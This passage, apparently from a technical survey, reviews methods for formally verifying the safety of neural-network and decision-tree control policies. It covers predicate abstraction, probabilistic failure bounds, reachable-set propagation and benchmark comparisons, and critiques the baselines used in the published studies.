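Only the transition test depends on the policy's internals, so PPA can verify any kind of policy for which a solver can decide that test. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applied PPA to ensembles of decision trees. Each tree checks a series of conditions such as x < 5.5 and outputs a number. For each action label, the policy adds up the numbers from several trees, and picks the label with the highest total.

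Jain and colleagues replaced Marabou with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas only accepts constraints that limit one variable at a time, but a transition test also needs constraints such as x′ = x + 1. To express these, they add a tree for each pair of values that violates the constraint. The tree outputs a negative number δ for that pair and 0 otherwise, where δ is the lowest total that any label can receive minus the highest. This penalty is large enough to stop the label in question from being chosen, so any solution that Veritas finds satisfies the constraint.

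When x and x′ range from 0 to 10, ten of the 121 pairs satisfy x′ = x + 1, so the constraint needs 111 trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but these constraints usually have few variables. Real-valued variables have too many values to list, so the method uses the intervals between the thresholds at which the policy's own trees branch. This works because the policy treats all values within an interval the same.

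Jain and colleagues trained the tree policies to imitate neural ones. The trees usually performed about as well, and verifying them was often orders of magnitude faster. In several cases, the tool proved the trees safe, sometimes within seconds, while verification of the original network timed out after 12 hours. For small problems, deploying the trees may therefore be better than continuing to try to verify the network.

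However, a proof for the trees does not carry over to the network they imitate. In one task, which involved a small robot with real-valued distance sensors, the neural policy could drive into a wall, but the trees trained on it turned away at the last step and were safe. Jain and colleagues attribute this to chance, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference.

For another neural policy that never hits the wall, verification time stayed constant no matter how far from the obstacle the robot started. PPA could prove safety with the same local argument each time, much as it needs only the policy's choice at x = 7 to prove the cart safe. A bounded check would need another copy of the network for every extra step.

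### Bounding the probability of failure

Under the definition used so far, a policy is unsafe if even one unlikely path reaches an unsafe state. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended PPA to check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a chosen limit. An abstract transition now leads from one group to a probability distribution over groups, and its witness must match the whole distribution. This adds little time because most operators have only a few outcomes.

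Refinement becomes much harder. A single unsafe path proves nothing if its probability is below the limit, so a counterexample has to combine many paths. It consists of a start group and an adversary, a rule that picks the worst operator wherever several share the policy's chosen label. The tool collects the unsafe paths that this produces, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the limit. The counterexample can then be spurious for four reasons:

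- The system cannot follow one of the paths.
- The policy would not choose one of the paths.
- The system can follow each path, but no single start state allows enough of them to exceed the limit.
- The policy takes each path from some start state, but does not take them all from the same one.

The first two reasons also occur in ordinary PPA, and the tool handles them in the same way. For the other two, it splits the start group. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the abstraction has two unsafe paths, each with probability 0.3, which together exceed the limit. If one path is possible only from x = 0 and the other only from x = 2, the real probability is 0.3 from either state. The tool adds the predicate x ≤ 0, which puts the two start states in different groups.

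The fourth check is deliberately incomplete. The tool selects one set of paths with enough total probability and checks whether the policy can take all of them from a common start state. If it can't, the tool refines the abstraction and tries again, even though another set might still prove the policy unsafe. As before, every refinement separates at least two states, so the process ends with a correct verdict if the system is finite.

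*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) used abstraction for policies that choose their actions at random. Its method splits each group into parts and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action in each part. It builds the abstraction for a fixed number of steps k, so its result, like that of a bounded check, holds only up to k steps. The 2026 method covers runs of any length, for policies that always choose the same action in a given state.

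The tool can also search for the probability itself by adjusting the limit. The abstraction gives an upper bound because it includes every real behaviour, and the confirmed paths give a lower bound. The search stops when the bounds are within 0.05 of each other. If time runs out first, the current bounds are still valid.

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on versions of their benchmarks in which, for example, blocks may fall onto the table. The search finished on 16 of 32 instances. For one six-block policy, it placed the highest probability of failure between 0.27 and 0.30. In ten of the 16, the policy fails with probability at least 0.95 in the worst case. Most of the other runs reached the time or memory limit with much wider bounds, such as 0.1 to 1. One cause is that the tool needs many paths when each is improbable. It had to collect more than 10,000 on eight instances, six of which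 did not finish.

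## Carrying sets of states forward when the state is continuous

Controllers for physical systems mostly work with real-valued states such as positions, speeds and angles. Explicit enumeration cannot visit every such state, because there are infinitely many positions even between 0 and 0.1. Limiting the states to numbers a computer can store still leaves 2^64 combinations (about 1.8 × 10^19) for two 32-bit variables, and it omits the positions a real car can take between those numbers.

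### What a grid proves

Running the policy from every point on a grid over the state space tests only those points. For example, a policy that is safe when started from states 0.1 and 0.2 may still crash from 0.15.

To get a proof, the search has to treat each grid cell as a set of states. For every cell it reaches, it adds all the cells that some state inside could move to. This is difficult because the network may choose different actions within one cell. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, avoid this by training the network with the borders of the current cell as input, not the exact state, so it picks the same action everywhere in the cell.

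In the Mountain Car example, the current cell covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. Accelerating to the right leads to positions from 0.11 to 0.39 and speeds from 0.015 to 0.025. This region overlaps four cells, so the search marks all four as reachable, although the car can reach only parts of them.

The result is an over-approximation, as with predicates. A "safe" verdict holds for every real-valued state, but an unsafe path may be spurious. The proof also covers only a network trained on that grid. Jin and colleagues found that finer grids give better policies but take more computation to verify. With ten intervals per variable, a model with two variables has 100 cells, and a typical drone model with 12 variables has 10^12.

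Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also use policies that are constant on each cell, but they carry smaller boxes forward instead of rounding up to whole cells. They cut a box only where it crosses a border between cells. If all the boxes at one step lie within those of the step before, and none has touched an unsafe state, the policy is safe for all time. If the check fails, their method tries different actions in individual cells, going back one step at a time until it finds a change that avoids the unsafe states.

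### Pushing a set through the network

Set propagation also works for networks that nobody trained on a grid. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, beginning with the start states.
2. Bound what the network can output anywhere in that shape.
3. Use these bounds and the system's equations to find a shape that contains every possible next state.
4. Stop if the new shape overlaps the unsafe states. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

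If the system moves continuously between decisions, the analysis must also cover the states it passes through. In most of this literature, the network outputs a number, such as a force, rather than an action label.

The simplest shape is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed vectors, each multiplied by any factor from −1 to 1. A star set is similar but allows further linear constraints on the factors, and a polyhedron is any region described by linear inequalities. More flexible shapes fit the set of states more closely but take more computation.

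*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) finds each side of the next box by using a solver to compute the smallest or largest value a variable can take. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, in which a tool computes guaranteed bounds for the network and the system together without solving the problem exactly.

These faster methods relax the ReLUs, as MILP solvers do before they start splitting. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere from −2 to 3, they allow every output h in the triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.6(z + 2). A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no triangle and adds no error.

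### How the error builds up

Suppose a cart has a real-valued position x and speed v, both between 0 and 1 at the start. At each step, x becomes x + v and v becomes v + u, where u is the push that the network chooses:

- h1 = ReLU(−0.5x − 1.5v)
- h2 = ReLU(0.5x + 1.5v)
- u = h1 − h2

The two neurons together give u = −0.5x − 1.5v, so the new speed is −0.5(x + v). Since the new position is x + v, the speed after the first step is always minus half the position. From then on, the cart halves its distance to 0 at every step and never passes 0. Let the unsafe states be those with x ≤ −0.75.

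After one step, x lies between 0 and 2 and v between −1 and 0. A box records these two ranges but not the relation between x and v. It therefore includes the state x = 0, v = −1, which cannot occur. One step later, a cart in that state would be at x = −1, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

| Step | True positions | Positions with a new box at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
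| 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | −2 to 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.25 | −3.25 to 3.5 |

The true range halves at every step while the box gets 50% wider. The bounds in this example are exact for the box they start from, so all the error comes from replacing the set of reachable states with a box.

Loose boxes also make the network harder to analyse. For the states that the cart can reach after one step, h2 is always 0, but within the box both neurons can be active or inactive, so a tool that relaxes undecided ReLUs would now add further error. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example from the tool Polar, whose error margin for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. The paper found that most of the looseness came from approximating the network, and it too recommends training on cells.

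A zonotope can remove the error. For the cart, it starts with centre (0.5, 0.5) and directions (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). After one step, the centre is (1, −0.5) and both directions are (0.5, −0.25). This zonotope contains exactly the reachable states, all of which satisfy v = −x/2. Zonotopes also lose precision when ReLUs are undecided, because each relaxed neuron adds a direction for its error.

Another remedy is to split the start set. If we cut the cart's start box into four equal squares and follow each separately, the lowest position at step 2 rises from −1 to −0.5, which is enough to prove the first two steps safe. However, in a system with 12 variables, halving the range of every variable produces 4,096 boxes.

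Chang and colleagues point out that policies that choose between action labels make the problem worse. In a version of the earlier cart example with real-valued positions, the policy switches from moving right to moving left at x = 5.5. A box from 5.4 to 5.6 contains positions on both sides of the switch, so some move to about 6.5 and others to about 4.5. A single box around all of them is ten times as wide as the original. Keeping two boxes avoids this widening, but the number of boxes can double at every such step.

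### One long query, many short ones, or something between

A single unrolled query, as in bounded-length verification, preserves the relationships between variables. For two steps of the new cart, the query contains the equations for both steps, and the solver finds that x cannot fall below 0. The query needs one copy of the network per step, whereas set propagation analyses one copy at a time. Papers in this field usually call the stepwise form "concrete" and the unrolled form "symbolic".

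Unrolling avoids the looseness of repeated boxes, but other sources of error remain. If the equations contain sines or cosines, the formula usually approximates them. Chang and colleagues, for example, put straight lines above and below the cosine that describes Mountain Car's hillside. Keeping the sets exact also takes a lot of computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of an exact set grows in proportion to the number of undecided ReLUs, which depends on the size of the start set, the size of the network and the number of steps. To limit this complexity, the method replaces some ReLUs with triangles and scores each candidate by the triangle's area.

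Chang and colleagues tried both a single query for the whole run and stepwise queries on the same tasks. The single query reached at most 38 steps of Mountain Car (64 with decision trees) and ten of Cart Pole within 60,000 seconds. The stepwise form covered 200 steps of Mountain Car and 25 of Cart Pole. One of the Mountain Car networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so a single query covering 200 steps would contain 12,800 ReLUs. Each stepwise query contained 64, or 128 when it covered two steps. In the stepwise form, decision trees made verification up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on Cart Pole.

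Unrolling a few steps at a time is often a good compromise. Suppose each query for the new cart covers two steps, and we draw a box only after every second step. The box after step 2 has x from 0 to 1 and v from −0.5 to 0. The box after step 4 has x from −0.25 to 0.5 and v from −0.25 to 0.125. The box after step 6 lies inside the one after step 4, so the cart stays in the step-4 box at every later even step. One-step queries from these boxes show that x stays at −0.5 or above at the odd steps. Two copies of the network are therefore enough to prove the cart safe for all time, while drawing a box at every step fails at step 2.

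*OVERT* (2021) uses this approach. On one benchmark, it covered 25 steps with two ten-step queries and one five-step query, and used 22 one-step queries to compute the sets at the steps in between. This took just under 12 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for one-step queries alone. For another system, long queries became too large and had to be shortened, which reduced the gain in precision.

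The number of steps to unroll depends on the system and the time available. *TTT* (2024) chooses this number by lengthening queries until it estimates that one more step would exceed the time limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026) runs the low-compute stepwise analysis once over the whole horizon, then uses the resulting ranges to build tighter bounds that keep the links between steps.

### How many steps current methods can prove

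Training can make a policy easier to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a policy to pass a safety check for one step, then two, and so on, and keep training it on start regions where it came close to failing. The table compares the number of steps for which they could prove safety from every start state with the best result from existing training methods.

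| Task | Wu and colleagues | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 80 | 8 |
| Steering a car around moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 |

These horizons are short in real time. A drone step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The proofs also apply to small neural networks that approximate how the vehicles move. In tests over 500 steps, however, none of the ten million sampled starts led to a violation.

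Looseness in the computed sets can greatly limit what existing methods are able to prove. One policy for the drone with moving obstacles was safe for 50 steps from 99.7% of sampled starts, yet the verifier could not prove it safe for 50 steps from any start region.

Wu and colleagues also calculate bounds for several steps at a time, passing a box from one stretch to the next. For lane keeping over 20 steps, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training on one start region from 186 seconds to 25. They needed several policies, each for a different part of the start set, in every task except lane keeping. A single policy for the three-dimensional drone passed in only 75% of start regions. The single lane-keeping policy had an average reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best existing method.

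For policies that choose actions at random, the goal is to find an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for cruise control and six for a pendulum within a three-hour time limit. The shape used to enclose the states could decide the result. For the ball with a large set of starting states, boxes gave a bound of 0.63 after 30 minutes, which is almost useless. Octagons, which also constrain sums and differences of two variables, gave a bound of 0 after 33 minutes and so proved the policy safe for those 20 steps. In the cart example, an octagon would include the constraint that x + v lies between 0 and 1 after the first step, and so give the exact range of positions at step 2.

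Yang, Chen and Li (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, combine this kind of check with training on cells. The action probabilities are the same throughout a cell, so evaluating the network once gives them exactly. They report tighter limits over longer horizons than the previous best method.

#### The annual competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to find a proof on some of the benchmarks.

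| Benchmark | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust policy | 20 | not solved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not solved |
| Navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Drone | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not solved |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | not solved | not solved | not solved |
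| Pole on a cart | 500 | smaller start set only | not solved | not solved |

Some systems can thus be verified over fifty decisions, but the tools perform very differently on the same problem. Much of the time goes into splitting the start set. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's start set into 1,024 boxes and the standard navigation policy's into 640. The robust navigation policy, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, needed 25.

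Several proofs hold only for much smaller start sets than the benchmark specifies. For the pole on a cart, CORA reduced each of four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the drone correct only after shrinking six starting ranges to a hundredth of their width, which leaves 10^−12 of the volume.

In spacecraft docking, the safe speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this curved safety condition. Accumulated overapproximation probably also contributes, since CORA's simulated runs stay stable while its computed set "explodes over time".

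The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The 2026 round reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the verdicts barely changed, though JuliaReach became faster. Its proof for the double pendulum, for example, took 14 minutes instead of 40.

Only one benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has a policy that chooses among action labels. Its networks select one of nine instructions each second, and the pilot can often respond with any of three accelerations. The system should be safe for every sequence of responses over ten seconds, and there can be as many as 3^10 = 59,049. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this kind of system and needed custom programs. None of the tools covered all the responses, only those of a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For the middle acceleration,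 they proved two of the four initial climb rates safe and found violations for the other two.

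## What the published comparisons measured

Three studies have compared policy predicate abstraction with more direct methods. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues tested it against their own enumeration and bounded-length checks. The 2023 study used nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and the 2026 study used five probabilistic model checkers. Every run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The abstraction usually did better, often by a wide margin. But the tasks have far fewer relevant states than they appear to, and a more carefully built enumerator could probably have solved more than half of the 2023 tasks.

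### Tasks and policies

The 2022 study took four domains from the planning literature:

- **Racetrack.** A car drives on a small grid map and must not hit a wall. It starts from any of 1,000 randomly chosen states. The model checks for a collision only where a move ends, so a fast car can jump over a thin wall.
- **Blocksworld.** The policy stacks six or eight blocks, and the only unsafe arrangement has every block on the table. At the start, a block may rest only on the table or on a block with a higher number. Six blocks allow 203 such arrangements, and leaving out the unsafe one gives 202 start states.
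- **8-puzzle.** Eight tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame, and one particular tile must never reach one particular position.
- **Transport.** A truck delivers 15 packages along a road with ten stops, the last of which is across a bridge. Crossing with more than one package on board is unsafe.

In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, moves can fail, and a failed move raises the cost variable of the block or tile. A policy is cost-aware if it takes these costs into account and cost-ignoring otherwise.

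For each task, Vinzent and colleagues trained three networks with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action. Each network has two hidden layers, with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. During training, reaching a goal state gave a positive reward and reaching an unsafe state gave a negative one.

### Enumeration and bounded checks in 2022

Enumeration settled each Racetrack policy in less than a second and ran out of memory on everything else.

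| Task | Start states | Can moves fail? | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 1,000 | no | under 1 s |
| 6 blocks | 202 | yes | out of memory |
| 8 blocks | 4,139 | yes | out of memory |
| 8-puzzle | 4,900 | yes | out of memory |
| Transport | over 11.7 million | no | out of memory |

The size of the start set explains the failure on Transport but not the other failures. The 6-block task has only a fifth as many start states as Racetrack. The 6-block task is hard because moves can fail, which lets the six cost variables take a huge number of combinations, much like the cart's counters. Vinzent and colleagues add that their policies mostly choose possible moves, so runs rarely get stuck early and failures have time to accumulate. Racetrack is the only task with neither a huge start set nor moves that fail.

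The bounded check found short violations but did not reach much longer paths. Each cell below lists the results for 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer.

| Task | Shortest violation (steps) | Time to find it | Longest length checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3, 3, 3 | 37 s, 40 s, 317 s | 12, 11, 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | none found | | 6, 5, 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | none found | | 5, 5, 4 |
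| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 2, none, none | 73 s | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | none found | | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1, 1, none | 57 s, 20,548 s | 2, 1, 0 |

Vinzent and colleagues kept the check running after it found a violation to see what length it could reach. A length of 0 means that the solver could not finish checking even one decision in 12 hours.

The abstraction proved every group of start states safe in both Blocksworld tasks and 4,839 of 4,900 groups in the 8-puzzle. At this level of detail, each start group in the 8-puzzle corresponds to one arrangement of the tiles. The 61 unproved groups may still be safe, because the abstract paths from them may be spurious. However, the bounded check found a two-step violation for at least one 8-puzzle policy.

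Vinzent and colleagues warn that the comparison "needs to be handled with care", because a bounded check proves safety only up to a certain length and only the abstraction method received predicates as input. They added the cost predicates last, because costs matter least to safety, but apparently left the cost variables in the enumerator's model.

### How many states matter

Dropping the costs would have changed the results a great deal. Without them, a Blocksworld state is just an arrangement of blocks in towers, with possibly one block in the robot's hand. The numbers of such states are small enough to work out:

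| Task | Start states | All states without costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks (added in 2023) | 14 | 125 |
| 6 blocks | 202 | 7,057 |
| 8 blocks | 4,139 | 695,417 |
| 8-puzzle | 4,900 | 362,880 |

If a move fails, a cost-ignoring policy receives the same arrangement as before and selects the same move again. An enumerator without cost variables therefore has only one path from each start state. Even at the 320 states per second that COOL-MC reached on its collision-avoidance task, visiting every arrangement would take 36 minutes for eight blocks and 19 minutes for the 8-puzzle. With batched evaluation, it should take about a second. This assumes that cost-ignoring networks do not receive the costs as inputs, as the name implies, and that a failed move changes only the cost. None of the three studies includes such a run.

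Published state-space sizes can overstate the difficulty of enumeration. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) list at least 10^14 states for Transport and call exhaustive enumeration infeasible on their benchmarks. Their figure fits a count of all combinations of variable values. Ten truck positions, with 16 possible values each for the truck's load and the ten package counts, give 1.8 × 10^14 combinations, but nearly all of these have the wrong total number of packages. With 15 packages, there are at most 32.7 million states (see the section on enumeration), about five million times fewer.

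The figure of at least 10^10 for six blocks probably has the same problem. In the 2022 model, separate variables record whether each block is clear, whether the hand is empty and how many blocks are on the table. The blocks' positions already determine all of these, so the extra variables can inflate the nominal count by a factor of up to 896 without adding any real states.

### The comparison with nuXmv in 2023

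In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues used the version of the abstraction that finds its own predicates, which made the test fairer. They left out Racetrack, because enumeration solves it easily, and added the 4-block task. With three network sizes, and both kinds of policy for tasks that have costs, this gave 27 instances, each pairing one task with one policy. They did not run enumeration again, even though the 4-block task is the smallest Blocksworld task in any of the studies.

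The table shows the results with witness splitting.

| Task | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | safe, 255 s | safe, 281 s | safe, 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | safe, 29,156 s | open | open |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | unsafe, 281 s | safe, 39,868 s | safe, 42,286 s |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 370 s | safe, 604 s | safe, 25,082 s |
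| 6 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 2,413 s | safe, 1,324 s | open |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | unsafe, 169 s | open | open |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | unsafe, 8,039 s | open | open |
| Transport | unsafe, 1.3 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1.4 s |

The abstraction proved 14 policies safe and six unsafe, and left seven undecided. Vinzent and colleagues also tried six nuXmv methods, including two kinds of bounded check, k-induction combined with predicate abstraction, and IC3. None proved a policy safe, although five of the six can prove safety in principle. IC3 and nuXmv's explicit form of predicate abstraction did not finish on any instance.

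nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, so Vinzent and colleagues encoded each network as constraints in its input language. They argue that standard tools are not designed for conditions with one case distinction per neuron. The results support this, and they show that a general model checker is a poor choice for such policies. They do not show that abstraction is necessary, because nobody tried the obvious alternative of running the network on each state.

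That alternative could probably have settled all 12 cost-ignoring instances, which include nine of the 14 safety proofs and two of the seven open cases. For the 8-puzzle, it would have replaced two proofs that took more than 11 hours each. Transport's 32.7 million states should also be manageable, which would bring the total to 15 of 27 instances.

The cost-aware policies are a better test of the abstraction, since an enumerator has to include their costs in each state. The abstraction proved five of these policies safe. Three are for four blocks, where enumeration might still work, because there would be at most 1.25 million states if each cost had ten possible values. The same assumption gives up to seven billion states for six blocks, which would not fit in 4 GB without much more compact storage. The two proofs for six blocks, which took 40 and 22 minutes, are therefore the clearest evidence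 in the study that grouping states can succeed where enumeration fails.

#### Finding violations

nuXmv did much better on the six unsafe policies. The next table compares its two bounded checks with the 2022 baseline and with the abstraction. "Simple" is nuXmv's name for a different encoding of the bounded check, which can also prove safety.

| Task, neurons per layer | Steps to violation | 2022 bounded check | nuXmv, standard | nuXmv, simple | Abstraction |
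|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 16 | 2 | 73 s | 17 s | 38 s | 281 s |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 16 | 4 | missed | 4,610 s | 811 s | 8,039 s |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware, 16 | 2 | not run | 11 s | 8 s | 169 s |
| Transport, 16 | 1 | 57 s | 246 s | 2,283 s | 1.3 s |
| Transport, 32 | 1 | 20,548 s | 1,500 s | 38,549 s | 64 s |
| Transport, 64 | 1 | missed | timed out | 16 s | 1.4 s |

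On the first three policies, nuXmv's faster bounded check was 17, 10 and 22 times as fast as the abstraction. Vinzent and colleagues describe this as one to two orders of magnitude, but all three factors are near the lower end. On Transport, the abstraction was faster by a factor of 189 for the smallest network and by factors of 24 and 11 for the other two, so their description of it as two orders of magnitude faster holds only for the smallest.

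The abstraction's settings can matter just as much. Its other refinement method, concretization exclusion, found the eight-block violation in 10 seconds, almost as fast as nuXmv, but took 335 seconds instead of 1.3 on the smallest Transport network.

### How strong were the baselines?

#### The bounded check

The 2022 bounded check missed two violations that other tools later found on the same type of processor under the same limits. For the cost-aware 8-puzzle with 16 neurons, it ran out of time after checking three steps, but the shortest violation takes four. For the largest Transport network, it could not check even one step, although one step is enough to reach an unsafe state. nuXmv's simple bounded check found that violation in 16 seconds.

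Changing solvers did not always help, however. The 2022 check outperformed nuXmv's standard one on the smallest Transport network, but both failed on the largest. A limit such as "three steps" therefore reflects the encoding and solver used as much as bounded checking itself.

Vinzent and colleagues did not present their baseline as the best possible. They called it straightforward and only loosely based on the work of Akintunde and colleagues, and the 2023 study calls it simple. It might also have scaled further with Marabou instead of Z3.

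Reusing results between steps can also speed up a bounded check. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes a check that computes the exact set of states after each step and starts the next step from that set. It could be much faster than a check based on Reluplex. For one pendulum controller, it found a violation at step 51 after about half an hour. The method may not transfer to these planning tasks, which have far more variables than a pendulum, but the result shows that 12 steps is not a general limit.

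#### The enumerator

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues called their enumeration naive. If the program generated all of Transport's start states before running the policy, it may have run out of memory without testing any of the policy's decisions.

Finding Transport's one-step violations requires much less work, because the truck must already be next to the bridge with at least two packages on board. Only 497,420 start states (4.2% of the total) meet this condition. A program could find every one-step violation by evaluating the network on each of these states and checking whether the policy drives the truck onto the bridge. At a million evaluations per second, this would take about half a second. The bounded check took almost six hours to find one such violation for the 32-neuron network.

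Vinzent and colleagues gave reasonable grounds for using simple baselines. No established competitor existed, and they had to build most of the tools themselves. They considered two stronger alternatives, star sets and an encoding of the whole abstraction for a solver, but judged both too hard to adapt to their setting. These grounds do not, however, make a baseline's failure stronger evidence against the method it is based on.

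#### The network as an automaton

The 2026 study compared the probabilistic version of the abstraction with Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. In its versions of the tasks, blocks can fall onto the table, tiles can slip into an unsafe position, and a truck carrying more than one package can drop one.

The model checkers solved one of 32 instances between them. Storm's explicit engine, which lists states one by one, took 180 seconds on a 16-neuron policy that ignores costs, with six blocks. The abstraction took less than 80 seconds on the same instance and completed 15 others. Storm calculates the probability of failure, while the abstraction gives an interval that contains it, here from 0.95 to 1. The abstraction still needed less than 80 seconds with a target interval width of 0.01.

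Storm succeeded only once, on a six-block policy, and failed on every instance of the smallest task, which has four blocks. The reason is unclear, but this six-block policy almost always fails in the worst case, so its runs may end early and visit few states.

These model checkers cannot call a neural network, so Vinzent and colleagues encoded each network as an automaton that computes the neuron values in internal steps, and connected it to the model of the task. ePMC and Modest can store these values as real numbers. For Storm, PRISM and PET, Vinzent and colleagues had to round the values and store them as integers. They acknowledge that rounding may change the policy's behaviour, but consider this the best available basis for comparing speed. They describe the work as a first comparison using straightforward encodings.

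The encoding puts an explicit engine at a serious disadvantage. The smallest six-block policy has 32 hidden neurons and seven outputs, so every decision requires 39 values. A normal program calculates these in microseconds and discards them, but when the network is part of the model, the checker has to handle the values as variables and the steps that compute them as transitions.

COOL-MC, available since 2022, avoids this because it calls the network from outside and, as Gross and Spieker point out, needs no encoding of it. The 2026 study does not include COOL-MC. The tool would need some adaptation because several operators can share the label that the policy chooses, which would produce a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain. Storm can check both.

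Dropping irrelevant variables would probably help here as well. In 15 of the 32 instances, the policy ignores costs. If the costs also do not affect the probabilities of slips and falls, dropping them leaves each of these 15 instances with at most 695,417 states.

### Sampling as a missing baseline

An even simpler method is to run the policy many times and watch for violations. Putrich and colleagues did this in their 2026 study, mainly about policies whose neurons compute "and" and "or" instead of ReLUs. For comparison, they applied the abstraction to 26 ordinary neural policies, with 24 hours and 16 GB for each. It finished on only five, and sampling runs found a violation in 18 of the 21 policies on which it timed out.

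No proof of safety exists for those 18 policies, and the abstraction ran for 24 hours on each without finding a violation that simulation could reveal. As Putrich and colleagues note, sampling can show that violations exist but can never rule them out. The same is true of a bounded check without a proof that its horizon is long enough, and sampling takes far less computation.

Many of the tested policies failed often, in up to 48% of sampled runs, so violations were easy to find. Sampling is much less useful when failures are rare. If one run in a million fails, 10,000 runs have about a 1% chance of catching a failure. Whether a solver or a full enumeration finds the failure does not depend on its probability. To test where sampling stops being enough, a benchmark would need policies that fail only rarely.

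### What the numbers show about each factor

**Horizon.** All six violations in the 2023 study are between one and four steps long, so it did not compare the methods on violations that take 20 or 100 steps to reach. In the 2022 study, the bounded check consistently slowed down as it added steps, but the number of steps it could complete ranged from 0 to 12. The tasks also differ in their operators, variables and start conditions, any of which may explain part of this range.

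**State count.** The cost-ignoring, 16-neuron policies for four, six and eight blocks come closest to a controlled series. The abstraction took 9, 255 and 29,156 seconds, growing by factors of 30 and 114, while the number of states excluding the cost variables grew by factors of 56 and 99. The abstraction apparently avoids the state explosion caused by the cost variables but not the one caused by the blocks. This is only a rough pattern from three policies, and adding blocks also adds action labels, network inputs and start states.

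Each task has a single start set, so no experiment measures the effect of its size. Transport has thousands of times more start states than the other tasks, but it also has a different unsafety condition, and its moves never fail. Checking one policy from 100, then 10,000, then a million start states would isolate the effect. This would be easy in Transport, by fixing the starting positions of some packages.

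**Network size.** In every 2022 task, the bounded check covered fewer steps with 64 neurons per layer than with 16. If only the total number of ReLUs mattered, four times as many neurons would cut the number of steps to a quarter. The number fell much less than that in Racetrack (from 12 to 7) and with six blocks (from 6 to 4), but it fell from 7 to 0 in the cost-ignoring 8-puzzle.

Each network is also a separately trained policy that behaves differently. The only unsafe policies outside Transport in 2023 were three with 16 neurons, so a short running time for a small network may just mean that there was a violation to find. Sometimes the larger network was faster to check. With six blocks and cost-aware policies, the abstraction took 2,413 seconds for 16 neurons and 1,324 for 32. nuXmv's simple bounded check ran more than a hundred times faster on the largest Transport network than on the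 smallest.

Small changes to a tool can outweigh all of these factors. When Vinzent and Hoffmann reran the abstraction in 2024 under the same limits, checking the largest cost-aware policy for four blocks took 36 seconds instead of 25,082, but the check of the largest cost-ignoring policy for the 8-puzzle no longer finished. They did not rerun nuXmv, so the gap between the tools may have changed.

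### What a stronger comparison would include

A stronger enumeration baseline could be built without new research. It would call the network directly, in batches, and drop every variable that affects neither the policy nor safety. It would also test each start state immediately after generating it, search breadth-first and store states compactly. More memory would help too, since Putrich and colleagues gave the abstraction four times as much memory as the 2022 enumerator had.

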